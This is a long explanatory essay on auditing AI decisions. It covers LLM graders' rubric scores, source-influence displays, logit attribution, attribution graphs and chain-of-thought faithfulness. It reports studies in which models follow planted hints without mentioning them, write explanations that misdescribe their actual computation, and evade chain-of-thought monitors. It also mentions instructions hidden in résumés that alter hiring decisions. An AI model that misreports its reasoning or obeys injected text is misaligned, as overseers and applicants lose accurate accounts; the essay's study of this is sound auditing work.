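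Updating a model can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. The prompt matters too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that more detailed prompts reduced judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points when they classified answers as accurate or not. An auditor therefore needs the model version, the prompt and a sample of human-graded cases.

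### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A developer can have the model grade each criterion in a separate request that leaves out its other marks. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper models, in another test added to the original plan. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from .31 to .16. Some halo probably remains because every request contains the whole essay, so the model can form the same impression each time.

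Grading each criterion in a separate request does not seem to make much difference to how language models compare with other judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges graded 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human judgments. The main conclusions were the same whether the language models graded one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. The case for separate requests is therefore strongest when somebody will use the individual sub-scores, such as for feedback to a student. Separate requests cost more, although the cost rises much less than the number of requests.

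An auditor who reruns a sub-score on another model and gets the same result may only have reproduced an error. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50.3 percent of the time.

### Whether the criteria account for the verdict

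Some systems prompt the language model for both sub-scores and an overall verdict. No formula connects the two, so the verdict may not follow from the sub-scores.

In Choi's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 94.0 percent of programs correctly when asked directly, but the weighted sum of its claims gave the right result for only 73.1 percent of the same programs. The two methods must have differed on at least a fifth of the programs, so the sum would be a poor explanation of the direct label. This does not show that the model ignored the facts in its claims when it labeled the programs directly, because the claims came from separate requests and the weights were Choi's.

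Hiring allows a more direct test, because researchers can change one qualification and leave the rest of a résumé the same. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models this way, using 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs. They asked the models for judgments in six forms, including a yes-or-no recommendation, a score out of 100 and a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear.

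Removing three required qualifications from a résumé for a software engineering job lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still recommended the applicant for the shortlist every time. The rubric was not a dependable safeguard either. Across the jobs, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26 percent of the missing qualifications, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 percent. A rule that rejected anyone without a required qualification would often fail with MiniMax-M3, because the rule can act only on what the model reports.

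To test whether a judge applied a criterion, a developer can change only the quality that the criterion describes and check whether its sub-score changes. This test gives stronger evidence than agreement with human graders. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that predictors blind to the quality being judged can reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets.

### Designs that make sub-scores easier to check

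Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, propose four principles for automated scoring in education. One is faithfulness, which they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. The other three are:

- **Grounded:** the calculation starts from things a person can find in the student's work.
- **Traceable:** each step has a defined purpose and clear inputs.
- **Interchangeable:** a person can carry out any step and replace the machine's result.

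AnalyticScore grades exam answers of one to five sentences. A language model first reads many students' answers and lists up to 15 statements that appear in them. For each new answer, a model then marks every statement as directly paraphrased (2), partly paraphrased (1) or absent (0). A regression fitted to human-graded answers gives each mark a weight, and the sum of the weights determines the grade. A teacher who disagrees with a mark can change it and recalculate the grade.

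Kim and colleagues measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. AnalyticScore averaged 0.72 over ten exam questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.63 when it graded the answers directly, and the best specially trained model scored 0.78. The agreement between two human graders was 0.88.

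Here, unlike in MARS, the rule did better than a direct verdict. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues fitted the weights to human grades, although the tasks and models also differ. The middle mark, for partly paraphrased statements, is the weakest part of the breakdown. People and models mostly agreed on which statements were absent but much less often on which were partly paraphrased, so a teacher with limited time should check the middle marks first.

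Essays are harder to reduce to a list of statements. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, which turns a written rubric into a fixed checklist, with 20 items in the paper's tests. The software uses the same checklist for every text and stores it with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change. The language model marks each item 0, 1 or 2, and the software averages the marks for each trait, such as organization. If a trait has five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the essay earns 6 of 10 possible points, which becomes 4 on a scale of 1 to 6.

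The model must also support its marks with evidence, usually word-for-word quotations, and the software checks that each quotation appears in the essay. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may still fail to justify the mark. For criteria that are hard to support with a short quotation, the model can report lower confidence or flag the essay for human review.

The instructions also include an "Anti-Halo Constraint", which forbids the model from giving every trait the same score without a justification. This may make the model consider the traits separately, but it could equally lead the model to vary its scores just to comply, so varied scores are not evidence of separate judgments.

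RULERS combines the trait scores using a regression fitted to 200 human-graded texts. The regression uses the trait scores, their squares and their products, and RULERS then adjusts the results to match the distribution of the human grades. An auditor can repeat this calculation exactly, but a trait does not add a fixed amount to the final score, as it would in a simple sum. Because the products are interactions between traits, dividing the score among the traits would require a method such as Shapley values, which involves choices of its own.

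RULERS agreed with human graders better than four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and model. On one set of essays, GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.458 when it graded directly and 0.708 with RULERS. Hong and colleagues applied the same kind of regression to the direct grades, which raised their kappa to 0.541, so the regression alone does not explain the improvement. Part of the remaining gain may come from having more numbers to fit, since RULERS gave the regression several numbers per essay instead of one.

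In their hiring audit, Roy and colleagues checked whether a model's decision, its assessment of each qualification and its stated reasons agreed with each other and with the résumé. They also tested attempts to change the decision without permission, including through instructions hidden in a résumé. In all 93 cases where the decision changed as the attacker wanted, new errors appeared in the justification. For example, a model might record a missing qualification as met. Errors also appeared in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, so a correct decision does not guarantee a correct record.

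A fixed rule would prevent one of these problems, a decision that contradicts the recorded assessments. It would not help if the attack had changed the assessments, because the rule would produce a wrong decision from a record that looked consistent. The auditor still has to compare the assessments with the résumé. Roy and colleagues also want the record to keep exceptions separate from assessments. If an authorized manager waives a requirement, the record should still list the qualification as "not met", with the waiver beside it. They note that none of these checks establishes how the model reasoned internally.

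### Percentages that are not contributions

Some displays look like score breakdowns although their numbers are not parts of any total. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, propose one for assistants that consult several data sources before they answer. The display ranks the sources by an "influence score" between 0 and 1. Separate software calculates the score from how similar the source's text is to the answer and to the steps the model wrote along the way:

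score = 0.40 × similarity to the answer + 0.30 × average similarity to the steps + 0.20 × share of steps above a similarity threshold + 0.10 × directness

Directness is 1 if no written steps came before the source, and it falls as the number of steps grows. If there were no steps, the software drops the two middle terms and changes the other weights to 0.80 and 0.20.

In one demonstration, an assistant gave career advice to a fictional student. The student's social media profile had a similarity of 0.68 to the answer and a directness of 1, so its score was 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1, or 0.74. With the same directness, a source with no similarity to the answer would still have scored 0.20. The scores of the five sources add up to 2.93, so they cannot be shares of the answer. Anbalagan and colleagues warn that a score of 0.70 does not mean the source contributed 70 percent, but a user who sees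 only the display could easily think it does.

Similarity can also be a poor measure of how much a source influenced the decision. A background check that returned only the word "failed" might decide a case while sharing almost no text with the answer. A long report could score highly because the answer summarizes it, even if the recommendation would have been the same without it.

Anbalagan and colleagues nevertheless treat the ranking as evidence of what drove the answer. In an investment example, company finances scored 0.70 and financial news 0.66, and they conclude that the finances mattered more, but a gap of 0.04 in similarity is weak support for that. Their better evidence comes from removing each source and running the assistant again. The new answer's similarity to the original was 0.78 when the finances were removed and 0.93 when the news was removed. In their other two examples,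 removing the top source also changed the answer more than removing the bottom one. But three examples with made-up data are too few to show that higher scores generally mean more influence, and the comparison does not test the order of the sources in between.

In a trial with 50 people, 46 said the ranking helped them understand and trust the recommendation. This shows that the display is plausible, but not that it is faithful to how the system reached the recommendation. The most informative part of the design is a button that lets users exclude a source and ask again. When the career assistant ran without the social media profile, it recommended data scientist instead of policy analyst, which is direct evidence that the recommendation depended on that profile.

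## What a breakdown leaves out about the computation

Rerunning the career assistant without the student's profile does not show what the assistant did with the profile in the original run. Every breakdown computed from inputs and outputs has this limit, however many runs the analyst makes.

### Two programs, one breakdown

Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have both a low income and high debt, and accepts everyone else. Two programs apply this rule.

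The stepwise program checks income first. If the income is adequate, it accepts the applicant and stops. Otherwise it checks the debt, and refuses the applicant if the debt is high.

The table program reads both facts and turns them into a row number, adding 2 for a low income and 1 for high debt. It then looks up the decision in a stored table, which has "refuse" in row 3 and "accept" in rows 0, 1 and 2.

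An analyst explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a reference person who has an adequate income and low debt. A refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0.

| Income | Debt | Stepwise program | Table program | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Low | Checks income, stops | Looks up row 0 | 0 |
| Adequate | High | Checks income, stops | Looks up row 1 | 0 |
| Low | Low | Checks income, then debt | Looks up row 2 | 0 |
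| Low | High | Checks income, then debt | Looks up row 3 | 1 |

The analyst's calculation uses only the last column. The Shapley value gives income and debt 0.5 each for both programs. Another formula might divide the score differently, but it would also give both programs the same breakdown because it would use the same four scores.

The breakdown leaves out at least four things:

- **Order.** The stepwise program checks income before debt. A version that checked debt first would get the same breakdown.
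- **Intermediate results.** The table program calculates a row number, which the stepwise program never does.
- **Unused alternatives.** The table program stores three decisions that play no part in this case. A real system might have a whole backup procedure for when a credit bureau does not respond, and the breakdown of an ordinary case would not reveal it.
- **Stopping rules.** Only the stepwise program can decide without reading the debt figure.

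The argument holds only if the two programs agree on every input the analyst tries. If the debt figure were missing, the stepwise program would still accept someone with an adequate income, while the table program would have no row to look up. An analyst who tried incomplete records could therefore tell the programs apart.

The version of TreeSHAP that relies on the training cases can also give different breakdowns for two trees that make the same decisions. Suppose that of 100 training applicants, 40 had a low income, 40 had high debt and 30 had both. If the tree checks income first, this version assigns 0.525 to the refused applicant's income and 0.175 to debt. If the tree checks debt first, the two amounts swap. The amounts still do not reveal which feature the tree checks first, because the debt-first tree would also produce 0.525 for income and 0.175 for debt if 75 of the training applicants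 had high debt and 30 of those had a low income.

### When behaviour is enough

One reply is that auditors often don't need to know the steps. They may want to know whether less debt would have changed a decision, whether men and women with the same finances get the same result, or whether a higher income ever leads to a refusal. The answers are the same for both programs, and an auditor can find them by running either one. The reply is correct for these questions, because an account of the steps would add nothing.

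Other questions concern the steps. If the lender has promised not to look at the debts of people with an adequate income, it can keep that promise with the stepwise program but not with the table program, even though both give every applicant the same decision. An auditor may also need to know whether a required identity check came before or after the decision. And if a system describes its steps to an applicant, decisions that match the description do not show that the system took those steps.

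The steps can also be evidence about untested behaviour. An auditor can test all four cases of the lender's rule, but not every text that a language model might receive. Barez and colleagues say that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They hope that studying a model's internal workings will help, but say it is unclear whether current methods can catch such failures.

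### Adding up the parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position. Every head and MLP block adds its output to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and these outputs. The model uses the final vector to calculate a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

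Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the parts:

logit ≈ (*u*·*e* + Σ *u*·*a*ᵢ + Σ *u*·*m*ⱼ) ÷ *s*

Here *e* is the starting vector, *a*ᵢ is the output of one attention head, *m*ⱼ is the output of one MLP block, and *u* is the candidate token's vector. The dot means multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. The model also normalises the final vector by dividing it by its overall size, *s*. Because *s* depends on all the parts together, the analyst keeps it at its value from the original run. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) includes normalisation in its version of the method, while *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves it out.

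Suppose a language model is about to write either "refuse" or "accept". The logit for "refuse" minus the logit for "accept" is the log-odds of "refuse" against "accept". Before normalisation, head A adds 3.0 to this difference. Normalisation divides this by *s*, which is 2 here, so head A contributes 1.5. The starting vector contributes 0.1, an MLP block 0.8 and head B −0.4. The total is 2.0, or odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "refuse".

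A head's output is a weighted sum of information from different tokens, so an analyst can divide the head's amount further by token, as both papers do. In the example, this division could show how much of head A's 1.5 came from the applicant's statement and how much from the lender's instructions.

Unlike the contributions of input factors, these amounts come from numbers that the model added while it was running. They are evidence about the process, but like a sum of sub-scores, they cover only its last step, so they do not show how the model computed head A's output.

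Sometimes a part's direct contribution is a good guide to its role. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Direct logit attribution suggested that certain heads lower the scores of digits already present in a particular column. To test this, the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with averages and measured how the scores of illegal digits changed. The results supported the suggested role, and heads for rows and boxes followed the same pattern.

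### Parts that act through other parts

Direct logit attribution counts only what a part adds directly to the final vector. Head A may also supply information that the MLP block uses, or head B may take over if head A stops working. The table shows what could happen in each case if an analyst removed head A, with *s* kept at 2 for simplicity.

| Part | Original run | Head A removed, MLP block relies on it | Head A removed, head B compensates |
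|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP block | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Head B | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

Head A contributes 1.5 in both cases, but removing it lowers the total by 2.2 in one and 0.4 in the other.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so encourages backups.

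*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct contribution. In the last column of the table, head A's contribution fell by 1.5 but the total fell by only 0.4, so self-repair made up 1.1. The paper reports self-repair in models of different sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers, though it rarely made up the full drop.

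A part of a model can compensate for the loss of another part even if serving as a backup isn't its function. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines heads that lower a word's score when earlier parts have already promoted it. When the researchers disabled three heads that normally promote the correct name in a sentence, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, so the name's score fell less than expected. Two of the suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of this compensation, which is called self-repair.

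An analyst who removes a part of a model and sees little change in the output cannot conclude that the part did nothing in the original run. It may have contributed most of the output, with another part taking over only after its removal.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how the parts of a model affect one another before the final addition. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a way to build such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

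A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a graph of neurons can be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, are far more numerous than the neurons, but only a few are active at any moment. People can often tell what makes a feature active, such as the word "digital". Each feature takes its input from the vector at one layer and can affect the substitute's output at that layer and all later ones. The model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model.

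The replacement model is an approximation. The largest version for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original for 50 percent of test prompts. That test left out the tokens the original model predicted with the most confidence. Goodfire, a company that replicated the method, reports 59 percent for its best transcoder.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the original MLP block, and keep the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

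With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum:

input to a feature = Σ (activation of an earlier node × weight of its connection)

Each term is one arrow, or edge, in the graph. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 2.0 and a connection of weight 0.6 contributes 1.2. The graph in effect joins together a set of score breakdowns, one for each active feature and one for the output, so it can include intermediate results, which a breakdown over inputs cannot.

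Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with arrows going out but none coming in. Like a line marked "other" in a set of accounts, they make the total correct, but nobody can tell what the amount is for.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

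This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using a method that needs no replacement model. They traced the same kind of question through ordinary neurons, found small groups of neurons that connected a city to its state, and changed the answer by adjusting those groups.

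### Carrying the one

The best-known example of a mismatch between a graph and a model's own explanation is also from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. The graph showed two sets of paths in parallel. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other computed the last digit, 5, using features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model combined the estimate with the last digit to get 95.

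When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition separately, during training.

A breakdown over inputs could not have shown the mismatch. Against a baseline of 0 + 0, the two inputs contribute 36 and 59 to the answer whether the model carries the one, combines an estimate with a last digit, or looks up the sum in a table.

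Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing some of its features in the model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have changed the answer to 92, but it changed to 91. The tests support separate paths for the size and the last digit but do not confirm every detail.

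The evidence that the model did not carry the one is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the parallel paths, because the graph covers only part of the computation and an extra step could be hidden in the error terms. Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as positions on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these positions, like the hands of a clock. One case also cannot show how often written reasoning omits what influenced an answer. Researchers have studied that question in separate experiments.

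### Whether the graph matches the model

The argument about the two programs also applies to the transcoder. It is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks, but it may compute them by a different method than the blocks use.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that turns every number into its absolute value, so that −3 becomes 3. One input made up 5 percent of the training data, and the transcoder developed a feature just for it, although the original layer treated it like any other. A graph with this feature would make it look as if the layer had memorized that input. Olah largely fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. These are preliminary results from a very simple model.

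Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps, because a feature can affect many later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, demonstrates this in a small logic network whose steps the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step routes and still matched the network's behaviour. The usual training penalty on active features can encourage such shortcuts, because they need fewer features. The researchers also found cases in real language models where cross-layer and ordinary single-layer transcoders led to very different accounts of the same behaviour.

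An auditor should be cautious about concluding from a short graph that a model skipped a step. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built from single-layer transcoders for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had a path through seven Copenhagen features. The graph built from cross-layer transcoders reduced that path to features in the first layer. This shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides any interaction that really took place between layers.

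*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features closely matched single neurons in the original models. In late layers, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match how the original MLP block responds to small changes. This is a reason to trust the neuron-like features more, but the others still have some value, because the transcoders had a feature for a particular two-word phrase about three quarters of the time, while the original models almost never had a single neuron for one.

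Even a graph that is accurate for the original run may not predict what happens after a change. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied sparse autoencoders, a related tool in which only a fixed number of features can be active at once, such as 16 of 32,768. Switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A standard graph misses these changes because it keeps the original list of active features.

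Li's alternative recalculates the list after each change. In one pair of layers, this cut the typical error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But it was worse than the standard graph at predicting the change in the model's output on a grammar task.

Switching off features one at a time has the same weakness as removing attention heads. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most features had no effect on the output when the researchers removed them individually, because other features had similar functions. On average, only about 185 features in the model Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect.

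Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error terms. The replacement score counts only complete paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error terms. The completeness score is more lenient and gives credit for each important node whose inputs come mostly from features or tokens. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

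Such scores can become outdated when a developer changes the model. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a language model but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Scores on prompts about other facts barely changed. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the replacement score. An auditor should therefore check the replacement score on the cases under review, and again after every model update.

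### What graphs cover today

Attribution graph research now extends beyond one company. Neuronpedia, a platform for such research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces models with up to 14 billion parameters, and computing a graph takes a minute or two at most. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator. When all 32 of the generator's MLP blocks were replaced, the images kept their overall composition but differed in fine details.

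How well a replacement model matches the original depends heavily on the task. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time on the study's own prompts. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 50 percent, which came from varied texts and excluded the easiest tokens.

The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it chose answer B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking B as the correct answer led to the output, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention patterns that the method holds fixed. Similarly, a graph of a language model's hiring decision could show that the model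 copied "reject" from an earlier judgment but not how it reached that judgment.

Reading a graph also takes skill. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of this work by having language models label and group the features, though it tested only one model on a limited set of tasks.

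A feature's label can be wrong even when it looks obvious. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered that grass is green, and both seemed to be about the color green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other did nothing, because it concerned the color codes that web designers use. Looking at which later features each one affected helped to tell them apart.

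Most graphs explain a single token, but a decision letter or written justification contains hundreds. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tried to find the parts of a model responsible for its explanation of a decision. A set of 24 parts seemed to recover the effect 2.42 times as well as randomly chosen parts, but the result did not hold up on separate data. When the researchers scored a whole sequence of text instead of one position, the method failed to find even a mechanism they knew existed. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) takes a more limited approach. It traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into a small graph for each sentence.

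Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. In the case closest to a professional decision, they described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and severe abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis.

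In another, less clear case, the model suggested asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

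## Written reasoning as an account of the decision

It can take a specialist hours to read an attribution graph, but anyone can read an explanation that a language model writes in ordinary sentences. Suppose an employer has a language model screen applicants for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The model rejects one applicant and writes:

> The job requires five years of experience and a current safety certificate. This applicant has three years, and the certificate expired in March. Applicants who miss both requirements do not go on the shortlist.

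This invented example of written reasoning, or chain of thought, presents its steps in order and includes an intermediate conclusion that the applicant misses both requirements. It also states a rule that a reader could apply to the next applicant. A score breakdown of the same decision might contain only "experience: −5" and "certificate: −4".

The written reasoning may still misdescribe how the model reached its decision. The model produces both the reasoning and the decision as outputs, and it learned to write such reasoning largely from people's explanations. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the one when adding 36 and 59, but its attribution graph showed a different method.

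### Reasoning before the answer and after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The answer can therefore depend on reasoning written before it, but not on an explanation written after it. An applicant who receives only the finished letter usually can't tell whether the reasons in it were written before or after the answer.

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer it has already settled on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal values. Before the model had written any reasoning,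 the probes predicted whether it would use a planted hint as accurately as a language model that read the entire reasoning. This suggests that the model often commits to an answer early, though a general tendency to follow hints would also be predictable in advance.

### Planting a hint

The most common test plants a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) scores the test this way:

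share acknowledged = switches where the reasoning credits the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 40 answers and the model credits the hint in its reasoning for 10 of them, the share of changed answers credited to the hint is 25 percent. The test uses only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

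Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. Such changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percent on 13 reasoning tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

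Those models wrote short explanations. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better, but their explanations were still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

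Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) report the most recent results in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, which covers eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and put a hint pointing to a wrong answer in a block of metadata around each question. Every model chose that answer more often with the hint than without it. They then took the rate at which each model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted the rate at which it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5, but only 3 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B.

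How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it left them unmentioned, so an auditor needs both rates. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was average at mentioning them, whereas GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and left the largest share unmentioned.

What an auditor can learn also depends on which text they read. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used a probe to identify cases in which a hint had driven the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The full output, including the reasoning, acknowledged the hint in 90.9 to 93.3 percent of these cases, but the final answer alone did so in only 24.4 to 40.9 percent. A rejected applicant would normally see only the final answer. However, the full reasoning also often discussed the hint when the probe found no reliance on it, so a reader would still have to work out which of the factors discussed had influenced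 the answer.

### Cutting or changing the reasoning

Researchers can also alter a model's written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the text off partway and made the model answer immediately. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the missing or altered text.

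The results varied widely across eight sets of questions. On three of them, models gave a different answer with the reasoning than without it less than 10 percent of the time, but on a set of algebra problems they did so more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models tended to depend less on their reasoning, probably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

Even if the answer doesn't change, the model may have used the text in the original run and had another way to reach the same answer, much as one attention head can take over when an analyst removes another. A changed answer is stronger evidence because it shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text may still leave out other things the answer depends on.

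### Tasks the model cannot do without writing

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make the best argument for trusting written reasoning in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They accept that a model can follow a simple hint without saying so and then justify the answer. But if following the hint takes more computation than the model can do before it writes the first word, it has to do some of the work in the text, where a reader can see it. Their experiments on Gemini models supported this.

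Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test with hints that require a calculation. In one, the planted wrong answer is the letter whose position equals (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the planted answer is C. Most models chose the planted answer without showing the calculation about as often as they chose it with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the excess over the no-hint rate fell from 38 percentage points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many hints, but it almost always showed the calculation.

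The models may have followed fewer of these hints because they could not decode them, or because having to reason about a hint explicitly made them less likely to rely on it. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, it became rare for them to use a hint without mentioning it.

Whether a task requires writing also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured this as accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy when the model had to answer immediately. For hints that involved multiplying large numbers, the difference was 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, which could usually do the multiplication without writing anything. Models still mostly wrote out hints that they could have decoded silently. The rate at which they silently followed hints never exceeded 30 percent for any combination of model and hint type. Writing out these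 hints seems to be a habit, and further training could remove it.

However, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need to write to reach an answer without needing to write about everything that influences it. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning could not be justifying an answer it already had.

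They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the model's reasoning many times with and without it. They calculated how many of the correct answers the fact must have influenced:

minimum share influenced = (rate of correct answers with the fact − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fact

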